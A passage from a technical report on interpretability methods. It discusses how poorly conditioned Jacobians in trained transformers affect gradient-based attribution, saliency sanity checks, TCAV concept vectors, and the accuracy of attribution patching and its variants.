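In the random-Q control, changing Q leaves each block's singular values and eigenvalues unchanged, because a unitary matrix preserves lengths. It changes only how the directions of different blocks relate to each other. In Llama the rank rises only from 7.1 to 16.5, so the uneven singular values of the individual blocks are enough to produce most of the collapse. In OLMo it rises from 55.5 to 305, so the collapse there depends on how the trained blocks line up. Random Q matrices make the blocks approximately free in the sense of free probability. A calculation that assumed freeness and combined the measured spectra of single blocks would therefore be fairly close for Llama but far off for OLMo.

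Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that eliminating non-normality largely removes the bottleneck. This is right for OLMo, where 314 directions is close to the untrained value of 326. In Llama, 45 directions are still only about 1 percent of the total, so the eigenvalues alone account for a large part of the loss of directions. The experiment also can't fully separate non-normality from uneven singular values, because setting N to zero replaces every singular value of a block with the absolute value of an eigenvalue, which usually makes the singular values less uneven.

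A product of mean Jacobians also calls for caution because it is not the network's Jacobian at any actual input. Ostrow and colleagues give an example in which many matrices all have the same steeply falling singular values, but the singular values of their average are nearly equal to one another.

### How blocks line up

In trained OLMo, the strongest output directions of each block overlap little with the strongest input directions of the next, though one might expect them to match if OLMo's collapse depends on how its blocks line up. Using the same overlap measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Fernando and Guitchounts found an overlap of 0.032 for trained OLMo and 0.016 for Llama, which is chance level. Without the identity part, OLMo's overlap averages 0.060 and reaches up to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14.

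In the two-coordinate example, blocks compound without such a match. Each branch adds the second coordinate to the first, so its output direction is perpendicular to the next branch's input direction. The effects still add up because the skip connections carry the second coordinate unchanged to every block, and every block adds it to the first coordinate. With 32 blocks, the corner entry is 32. If each block added the second coordinate with a random sign, the entry's magnitude would typically be about 5.7, the square root of 32.

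Aubry and colleagues measured this kind of agreement by comparing the leading singular directions of different blocks. Unlike Fernando and Guitchounts, they ran whole prompts, so attention had its normal context. Two blocks count as fully coupled if they share both their input and output directions. Training couples neighbouring blocks most strongly.

Average coupling also correlates with benchmark scores across the models tested (R² = 0.8). If coupling concentrates the product of the Jacobians on a few directions, concepts could be harder to read from the early layers of higher-scoring models. Nobody has shown that link directly, and the correlation could have other causes because the models come from different developers.

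### Other ways to linearize a model

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, also found very low ranks, but for a different kind of matrix called the detached Jacobian. In many open models, every operation has the form A(x)x, which is the input x multiplied by a factor A(x) that depends on x. For example, the activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) has sigmoid(x) as its factor. To compute the detached Jacobian, Golden records these factors during a normal run, holds them fixed, and differentiates only with respect to the remaining x. At x = 1, the ordinary slope of Swish is 0.93, and the slope with the factor fixed is 0.73. Golden also fixes the attention weights and the normalization scale.

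Golden reports in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that multiplying the detached Jacobian by the input reproduces the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The detached Jacobian breaks the existing output down into contributions from the input, whereas the ordinary Jacobian predicts how the output responds to a small change and does not reproduce the output when multiplied by the input. Golden writes that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away in embedding space.

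Golden uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It is never higher than the effective rank. For 100 short phrases, the detached Jacobian of the first token has an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so a single direction accounts for nearly all of the sum of squares.

Golden's cumulative rank counts how many input directions reach layer k, and it falls from layer to layer. Fernando and Guitchounts instead count how many directions at layer l reach the output, and that number rises towards the output. Only the second count matters for gradient readouts. When Golden measures each layer separately, the dimensionality peaks near the end, which agrees with the finding that late blocks pass on many directions.

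Ostrow and colleagues kept the full context and computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models. They differentiated the last block's output at one position with respect to the middle block's output at the previous position, so every path passes through attention at least once and no path consists of skip connections alone. They fit power laws to the leading singular values. A power law has no sharp cutoff, so an effective rank of seven, for example, does not mean that exactly seven directions pass and the rest are blocked.

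Fernando and Guitchounts mention two other methods that show a similar narrowing. Fu and colleagues fitted linear maps between the activations of successive layers, which explained only about 62 percent of the deeper layers' outputs. Jacobs and colleagues fitted linear dynamics to averaged states in a vision transformer. Neither method measures sensitivity at a particular input, so their agreement supports the general narrowing more than any specific rank.

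### What survives of the theory

The depth effect has the same direction after training as before it. Late blocks are closer to the identity than early ones. The effective rank of the Jacobian product is much higher near the output and falls most steeply at the early layers. The U shape of the condition number is consistent with this, because a late block that nearly deletes one direction raises the condition number even if it removes few others.

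In a trained model, too, attention and the feedforward network expand small changes, while normalization and skip connections counteract the expansion. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) found this in *Chaos in reason* by computing exact Jacobians for the separate parts of the model's blocks.

For untrained networks, a separate measurement confirms that distortion declines with depth. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats each block of two small Pythia models as a map on all positions of a 16-token text. In the first block of both models, the strongest direction grows about 3.3 times as much as the stream. In the last block, it grows 1.7 times as much in Pythia-70M and 1.5 times as much in Pythia-160M. During training, the average over all layers settles early, but individual layers keep changing.

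The theory predicts much less distortion than trained Llama shows. At width 4,096, it gives a participation ratio of 570 for 32 random blocks with LayerNorm, and 63 for 32 plain random layers without skip connections. Trained Llama has an effective rank of 6.7, and its participation ratio can't be higher than that, so it passes on far fewer directions from its input than even the plain random network. Stronger residual branches can't explain the gap, because in the theory they only bring a residual network closer to the plain one. Some property of the trained weights must concentrate the product of Jacobians in fewer directions, such as the very uneven singular values of Llama's blocks or the way OLMo's blocks line up.

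Part of the theory fails because it assumes that updates have equal average size. Under that assumption, branch strength falls roughly as 1/l, to about 0.03 near the top of a 32-block model. The estimate for Llama's late blocks is 0.37, more than ten times as much. Aubry and colleagues found that updates are about equally long in untrained models, but that the stream's length grows exponentially with depth in most trained ones. With exponential growth, each update remains a fixed fraction of the stream, so late blocks have more influence than the theory predicts.

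## Which failures of gradient attribution come from poor conditioning?

Trained transformers pass few directions from their early layers to the output, but this poor conditioning need not cause every failure of gradient attribution. Two thought experiments help to identify the cause. A failure comes from poor conditioning if it would disappear once all of the Jacobian's singular values were equal. A linear network can be badly conditioned but has the same gradient at every input, so a failure that cannot occur in such a network must involve something else.

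Researchers documented most of the well-known failures between 2017 and 2020, using image classifiers. Later work has corrected some of these results, and only a few of the tests below use transformers.

### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map should change if the classifier loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which could only be memorized, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

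Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradient entries to zero at every ReLU, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers had random weights.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a baseline, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the absolute values in the map still correlated with the original ones. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from multiplying by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random vectors, the input's structure still dominated the product. In a picture of a digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, and so is its product with any gradient. The outline would appear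 with any set of singular values, so poor conditioning does not cause it.

The problem with guided backpropagation is instead that its maps do not change when the last layer is randomized. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found this in *When Explanations Lie* after fixing a bug in earlier code that had kept the maps identical even when early layers were randomized. Most other methods that alter the backward pass failed in the same way.

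### Products of non-negative matrices

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and related methods send a score called relevance, rather than the gradient, back through the network. Several of them use the z⁺ rule, which divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and drops the negative ones. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, they receive 75 percent, 25 percent and none of its relevance.

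Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of such matrices converges to rank one as layers are added, provided that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. A rank-one matrix C = c γᵀ maps every vector v to a multiple of the same vector c:

C v = (γᵀv) c

Choosing another class changes v, but this affects the map only through the factor γᵀv. Researchers normalize the map before displaying it, so the choice of class can change only its sign.

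The proof has a simple geometric idea. Multiplying by a non-negative matrix mixes the columns of the product so far with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span. This cone gets narrower with each layer. For example, the columns of

A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

have a cosine of 0.8, those of A² have 0.976, and those of A⁵ have 0.99997. The singular values of A are 3 and 1, so A⁵ has a condition number of 243. Changing the sign of one entry gives

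[[2, −1], [1, 2]]

which rotates every vector and makes it √5 times as long. The columns of this matrix stay perpendicular in every power.

Directions converge much faster in wide layers. The difference in direction between two vectors with positive entries shrinks about 30-fold per layer when the layers are random matrices of width 512 whose entries are absolute values of normal variables. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, chains of non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of the classifier VGG-16 converged to a single vector, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

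To test trained networks, they propagated two random relevance vectors back from the top and measured the cosine similarity between them at each layer. In VGG-16 and the 50-layer residual network ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost every modified rule. The main exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value at a reference input. A version of LRP that gives negative contributions a large weight also converged less in VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

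Methods that converged therefore produced nearly the same map for different classes. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converged scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that the missing negative entries cause the collapse. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each feed into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT showed the same collapse.

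This is the clearest conditioning failure in the literature, because a single singular value comes to dominate the product. However, the badly conditioned matrices belong to the explanation method, and the network's own Jacobian can be much better conditioned. The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, but its maps still converged in the measurements.

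Sixt and colleagues state that the ordinary gradient does not converge to rank one, because its matrices have entries of both signs, which partly cancel. This is a good approximation at ordinary depths, but products of signed matrices lose directions too. After 16 critical ReLU layers of width 512, gradients for two unrelated outputs have a typical cosine of 0.25.

In trained Llama, the Jacobian through all blocks has an effective rank of 6.7, which implies that the gradients of unrelated tokens typically have a cosine of about 0.4 or more at the lowest layer. The gradients still depend on the chosen token, but much less than they would in a well-conditioned network.

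Some researchers tried to restore class dependence by subtracting a map for the other classes. Sixt and colleagues found that this makes the final map more sensitive to the class but does not prevent the convergence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another explanation for the insensitivity to weights, based on an alignment that builds up from layer to layer. This explanation requires milder assumptions than an earlier theory of guided backpropagation, and it predicts that maps will change if new weights destroy the alignment.

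### What the randomization tests can show

Passing a randomization test is weak evidence that a map is good. The structural similarity score depends on the covariance between two maps, so two maps of unrelated noise score close to zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that the test therefore favours noisy methods. Shattered gradients resemble noise, so a plain gradient map can pass simply because it is noisy.

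Binder and colleagues also compared the methods with an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers. For each map, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring image regions and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is consistent with the finding that such maps hardly depend on the class. As Sixt and colleagues note, standard image datasets show one class of object per picture, so a map that always marks the main object can do well.

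Skip connections further complicate the randomization test. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the output of a 34-layer residual network, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones because the skip connection carried most of the signal around that layer. In such a case, even a faithful attribution map should change little.

In a transformer, the expected change in a gradient map depends on which block is randomized. If the new branch has the same strength s² as the old one but is otherwise unrelated to it, the correlation between the old and new block Jacobians is 1/(1 + s²). With the values estimated earlier for Llama, this is about 0.73 for a late block and 0.07 for an early one. A gradient map may therefore be correct even if it barely changes when a late block is randomized.

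Even without skip connections, strongly active regions tend to stay prominent. Binder and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to two groups with the same number of activations, where those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution to a unit with random weights is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3 percent.

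*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results also depend on the task. It uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the sanity check on these pictures. Their maps highlight the relevant object and differ visibly from those of a random network, probably because training also changes the early layers, which guided maps still depend on.

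Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomization only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass.

### A constant added to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compared two networks that make identical predictions. One classifies handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The other receives the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its first-layer biases compensate exactly. If m is the vector added to the input and w holds a unit's weights, the new bias is

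b_2 = b_1 − wᵀm

Shifting the input by a constant and adjusting the function to compensate leaves all hidden activations, outputs and gradients the same, but changes gradient times input. For example, if f(x) = 2x and the single input is x = 0.5, shifting the input by −1 makes it −0.5, and the function becomes 2x + 2. The output is still 1 and the slope is still 2, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1.

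The Jacobian's spectrum can't explain this failure, because both networks have the same Jacobian at corresponding inputs. Multiplying the gradient by the input measures contributions relative to an arbitrary zero point, and the shift moves the data relative to that point.

Integrated gradients depends on the baseline in the same way. Kindermans and colleagues got identical maps for both networks with a black image, because black shifts along with the pictures, but different maps with an all-zero baseline. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform constant, both baselines failed and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. Adding the pattern to the baseline too restores the agreement, and is arguably the fairer comparison. The experiment is therefore more a warning about unstated baselines than a proof that integrated gradients is unreliable. Sarpong and Commey recommend always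 reporting the reference point.

The same issue affects concept readouts inside the network, where no activation is a natural zero. Suppose a model added a constant vector m to every activation at layer l and subtracted it in the next computation. The predictions and gradients would not change, but gradient times input for token q would change by w_qᵀ J_l(x) m. The Jacobian lens also multiplies its matrix by the whole activation, so m can change its output too. Directional derivatives along a concept vector would stay the same, because they use only the gradient and the direction.

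### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal. At x = 1, the function

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

has an output of 0.993 but a slope of only 0.034, because the curve has levelled off. This is called saturation.

With a second input, saturation can reverse a ranking. At the point (1, 1), the function 1 − exp(−5x_1) + 0.1x_2 has gradient (0.034, 0.1), which ranks x_2 first, although x_1 contributes 0.993 to the output and x_2 contributes 0.1. The gradient is correct about small changes, since raising x_1 by 0.1 adds about 0.003 to the output and raising x_2 by 0.1 adds 0.01. But it doesn't predict how much the output would fall if x_1 dropped to zero.

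Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. The method multiplies the average gradient between a baseline x̄ and the input by the distance between them:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ f′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

For the saturated function with baseline 0, this is the integral of 5 exp(−5α) from 0 to 1, which equals 0.993, the full change in the output. In practice, one approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. Using the midpoints of four equal steps gives 0.93, and using twenty gives 0.99.

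Saturation is a separate failure from poor conditioning. The Jacobian of a function with one input and one output has a single singular value, so its condition number is 1 even where the slope is tiny. A linear network cannot saturate, however poorly conditioned it is. Integrated gradients does not fix poor conditioning. In the linear network with J = diag(10, 0.1), the gradient is the same at every point on the path, so averaging leaves the two concept directions 1.1 degrees apart.

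Saturation and poor conditioning can occur together, however. If one unit in a layer has a slope of 0.034 and its neighbour has a slope of 1, the pair has a condition number of about 30. Integrated gradients can help here, because part of its path lies where the first unit has not yet saturated.

In language models, integrated gradients has shown little advantage over gradient times input. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using English passages and German-to-English translation. The tests blanked out the 5, 10 or 20 percent of input tokens that each method rated most influential and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, integrated gradients with 20 integration points did clearly better than gradient times input in only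 one, clearly worse in six and about the same in five.

Saturation may be rare for token embeddings, or the straight path from the baseline may run through vectors unlike any real token, where the gradients have little to do with the model's normal behaviour. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

All the gradient methods did better than random token removal, even though their gradients pass through every layer. Poor conditioning does less harm in this test because a method only has to find which token matters, not identify the concept in that token's vector. It can therefore lose most directions within the vector and still do well.

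Liu and colleagues also introduced two scores that don't use the target token. The Fisher Scope measures how strongly each input token affects the final-layer direction that most changes the predicted distribution. The Temperature Scope measures each token's effect on the length of the final vector, which controls the model's confidence. In most settings, these scores matched or beat the methods that use the target. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution. Poor conditioning could produce the same result. If the Jacobians for all input tokens lead to the same few output directions, almost any choice of output direction ranks the tokens similarly.

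### Small perturbations that change the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to a picture that alter its saliency map but not its predicted label. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. They also raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 at random in 512 ImageNet pictures, and on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack deliberately.

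The explanation is curvature. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. Ghorbani and colleagues work this out for a model with a single unit, S = g(wᵀx). Changing every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight changes the gradient by the relative amount

ε ‖w‖₁ g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of inputs even if the length of w stays at 1. With weights of equal size, it is 55 for a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels and 388 for one of 224 × 224. The comparison fits their finding that maps of small CIFAR-10 pictures are more robust.

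The one-unit model omits an important effect, changes in the ranking of the pixels, because it scales every entry of the gradient by the same factor. The ranking can change only with at least two units whose slopes respond differently.

A gradient can be fragile to small input changes even when the Jacobian is well conditioned. For example, the slope of |x| flips from −1 to 1 at zero, while its only singular value stays at 1. A linear network has no curvature, so its gradient is the same at every input, however badly conditioned the network is.

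The spectrum can amplify curvature, however. If a class score depends on the input through a hidden activation, its Hessian contains the term

Jᵀ H_a J

where H_a is the Hessian with respect to the activation and J is the Jacobian from the input to the activation. If J stretches an input direction tenfold, this term has 100 times as much curvature along it. A network with a few very strong directions can therefore have a few very fragile ones.

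Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the saliency method works correctly, since it gives the right sensitivity at both inputs. In this report's terms, such a map can be faithful to small changes and still be unstable. Methods that use no gradients can be unstable too. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that slight noise barely changed the classifier's predictions but greatly changed the explanations from occlusion and from LIME, which explains a prediction with a simple model fitted to perturbed inputs.

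### Concept vectors at different layers

TCAV scores depend on the layer at which a researcher trains the concept classifier. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call concept vectors v_1 and v_2 at two layers consistent if adding either one has the same effect on the later layer for every input. With f for the layers in between and a_1 and a_2 for the two activations, this means

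f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2

For small vectors, consistency requires v_2 to equal B(x) v_1, where B(x) is the Jacobian of f. Exact consistency is generally impossible because v_2 is fixed, while B(x) v_1 usually varies with the input. Nicolson and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. They found that concept vectors were inconsistent across layers and that TCAV scores for the same concept could conflict even between neighbouring layers. They recommend computing concept vectors at several layers.

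B(x) varies with the input because the network is nonlinear, but poor conditioning can make scores conflict even in a linear network. Suppose a_2 = B a_1, and a classifier at the first layer separates the examples with a boundary perpendicular to v_1. The same boundary at the second layer is perpendicular to (B⁻¹)ᵀ v_1, but consistent scores require the vector B v_1. These two vectors point the same way for every v_1 only if all singular values of B are equal.

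For example, if B = diag(10, 0.1), v_1 = (1, 1) and the class score has gradient (1, −1) at the second layer, the directional derivative at the first layer is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. At the second layer, the classifier's vector is (0.1, 10), so the derivative is 0.1 − 10 = −9.9. The TCAV score therefore drops from 1 to 0 between the two layers, although both classifiers sort the examples identically.

The result depends on how the researcher computes the concept vector. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original TCAV software trains a linear support vector machine by default, but a simpler approach takes the difference between the mean activations of the concept examples and those of random examples. In a linear network, this difference is v_1 at the earlier layer and B v_1 at the later one, so the derivative is 9.9 at both. Strong regularization pulls a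 classifier's vector towards the difference in means, so trained classifiers probably fall between the two cases.

Some misleading TCAV scores come from the examples or from how the network represents them, rather than from the Jacobian. Nicolson and colleagues also found that a vector trained for one concept can represent several related ones, and that in a skin-cancer classifier the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a vector meant.

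Adding examples doesn't always stabilize a TCAV score. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain that the variance of a concept vector usually falls in proportion to 1/N for N examples, but if the true derivative is zero, its estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative however large N is. They replace the sign with a smooth function, so that a derivative near zero counts as about one half.

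Poor conditioning makes the sign close to random for more concepts. With J = diag(10, 0.1), a tilt of one degree was enough to reverse the sign for the concept on the weak axis. Getting that sign right as reliably as with J equal to the identity would take about 5,000 times as many examples. The smooth score avoids the arbitrary jumps between 0 and 1, but for a concept this weak it may stay near one half even when the concept has a real effect.

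## How well does a gradient predict the effect of a real change to an activation?

A faithful readout predicts what happens when someone changes an activation. Researchers test this in language models with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy a single activation from one run into the other, and let the later layers recompute. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the correct completion is "John". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If copying the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) from the first run into the second raises the score a lot, that head carries information about who receives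 the bag.

Every patch needs its own run of the model, which quickly becomes too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the model Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If δ is the difference between the two activations and g is the gradient of the score, then

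estimated effect = g · δ

Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

### The second-order error

Let y(a) be the score as a function of the activation a, with everything else as in the original run. The true effect of a patch is

y(a + δ) − y(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian of y at a. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. When δ doubles, the first term doubles and the second quadruples, so an error of 10 percent of the estimate becomes 20 percent. The remainder grows with the cube of δ's length. It is at most C‖δ‖³/6, where C limits how fast H changes between a and a + δ.

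For a change to the residual stream at layer l, the chain rule splits the second-order term into contributions from the later blocks:

δᵀHδ = Σ_k g_(k+1) · f_k″[δ_k, δ_k] + a term from the final normalization

Here δ_k = B_(k-1) ⋯ B_l δ is, to first order, the change that reaches block k, f_k″[δ_k, δ_k] is the second derivative of that block's update along δ_k, and g_(k+1) is the gradient at the block's output. The sum has more terms for patches to early layers, although terms of opposite sign can cancel. Conditioning matters because δ_k appears twice in each term, so the curvature grows with the square of the stretching, as it does for saliency maps, while the linear estimate grows only in proportion to the stretching. Linear predictions should therefore be least reliable along the directions that the Jacobian stretches most.

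Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute the second-order term by differentiating g · δ once more, which gives Hδ without computing the full matrix H. Their reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the linear estimate. When the score is near 1, curvature may change the estimate's sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flags 89 percent of the components whose relative error exceeds 50 percent, but only 36 percent of the flagged components have errors that large.

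Adding the second-order term to the estimate helps when the change δ is moderate. Zhang and Wang measure the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the correction raised this error from 22 to 47 percent because the third-order remainder was too large. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one lowered the error to 18 percent.

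### How normalization bends the gradient

Nanda first tested attribution patching on GPT-2 Small. It worked well for attention heads, their queries, keys and values, and the outputs of most layers. It worked badly for the whole residual stream and for the first feedforward layer, which in GPT-2 Small acts partly as an extension of the token embedding. Nanda had expected it to work almost perfectly for the residual stream near the final layer, where little computation remains, but normalization made the estimates inaccurate.

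Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, LayerNorm scales a vector h of N entries to length √N. Its derivative is

(√N / ‖h‖) (I − ĥĥᵀ)

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1. The second factor removes the part of a change that lies along h, because lengthening h doesn't alter the normalized result. The output of one head is usually small and nearly perpendicular to the stream, so it loses little. A patch that replaces the whole stream can lose a lot.

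Suppose someone patches the stream after the last block, replacing h with a vector h′ of the same length at an angle θ to it. With h the model's score is −s, and with h′ it is +s. The true effect is 2s, but the gradient gives

s (1 + cos θ)

The gradient's prediction is 99 percent of the true effect for a 10-degree change, but only 50 percent for a 90-degree change. No blocks remain after this point, so the layer-to-output Jacobian is the identity and all its singular values are 1. Even a perfectly conditioned Jacobian can therefore mispredict the effect of a large change.

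Normalization can't be the only cause of attribution patching's error, however. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned four GPT-2 models while replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant. The models' prediction loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.1, but attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate. Most of the error in these models probably comes from attention and the feedforward layers.

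Baroni and colleagues also tested direct logit attribution, which estimates what an attention head contributes directly to a token's logit while holding the normalization scale fixed. Its average error was 49 percent of the average true direct effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the model without LayerNorm. Treating the scale as constant can therefore cause large errors, at least for the logit of a single token. A change of scale multiplies all logits by the same factor, so part of this error should cancel in a difference between two logits.

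### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get a low estimate. They worry less about overestimates, because a researcher can patch the top candidates and discard those that turn out to have little effect. They found two common causes of underestimates.

Attention weights can saturate, like the units of image classifiers. With everything else fixed, the attention weight on one token is a sigmoid function of its score. If a patch lowers the score from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.015, or 3 percent of the true change. Adding the second-order term raises this to 12 percent. If a patch instead raises the score from 0 to 6, the linear estimate is three times the true change.

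Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes. It removed most of the serious underestimates they found among attention components in Pythia-12B.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* sets the gradient through one layer at a time to zero, which breaks up such cancellations, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

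Kramár and colleagues checked the explanation on the three neurons that this step corrected most. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect for one and 12.2 times for another, while the median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect paths. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt pair, so the step helps less when researchers average over many pairs.

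Even without these fixes, attribution patching needed fewer model runs to find the most important components than every alternative tested in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The comparison did not measure how well its estimates correlated with the true effects.

GIM, a method from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), addresses another problem with the softmax. When one token's score falls, the softmax shifts weight to the other tokens. If the tokens carry similar information, the output barely changes and the gradient nearly vanishes, even though the tokens matter together. GIM adjusts the softmax gradient and holds the normalization scale fixed.

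GIM's benefit depends on the measure. In Zhang and Wang's comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 percent, and AtP\* lowered it to 2.9 percent. But on the five most important heads, GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. This may be because actually patching one head also lets the softmax redistribute weight, so the small gradient can be correct for that head alone.

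### Three rules for relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference δ but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) obtains these coefficients from an ordinary backward pass by treating parts of some operations as constants. This takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

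The first rule treats the normalization factor as a constant. In the last-layer example, its estimate is exactly 2s, which matches the true effect because h and h′ have the same length. If h′ were twice as long as h, the estimate would be 3s, but the true effect would still be 2s.

Activation functions such as GELU have the form xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is a factor between 0 and 1. The second rule holds this factor fixed, as Golden's detached Jacobian does. The resulting slope, Φ(x), is the average slope between 0 and x, so it gives the exact effect of setting x to zero. It can also predict other changes better than the true slope does. When x goes from −1 to 1, GELU's output rises by 1. The true slope at −1 is slightly negative and predicts a fall of 0.17, whereas the rule predicts a rise of 0.32.

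Many newer models multiply two branches in their feedforward layers. For a product uv with u = 3 and v = 2, setting both branches to zero lowers the output by 6. The gradient predicts a fall of 12, because it counts the whole product once for each branch. The third rule halves each branch's gradient, which gives the correct 6. But if only u drops to zero, the output still falls by 6, which the gradient predicts exactly, while the rule predicts 3. The rule therefore suits patches that change both branches by a large amount.

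Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. The table shows the two methods' Pearson correlations with the true effects, in that order.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feedforward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
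| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP raises the average correlation across models from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream and from 0.48 to 0.93 for feedforward outputs. The increase is smaller for attention outputs, from 0.82 to 0.91, and RelP uses no special rule for attention in these tests. Effects in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, remain hard to predict with either method.

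The experiments apply the rules together, so they don't show how much each one contributes. GPT-2 and Pythia have no multiplied branches, so their gains come from the first two rules alone. Pearson correlation is also sensitive to a few extreme values, so the very low figure for GPT-2 Small's feedforward outputs may come largely from its first layer, which Nanda had already found to be a problem. Researchers have since built the same rules into a version of the Jacobian lens.

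### Remaining blocks or component type?

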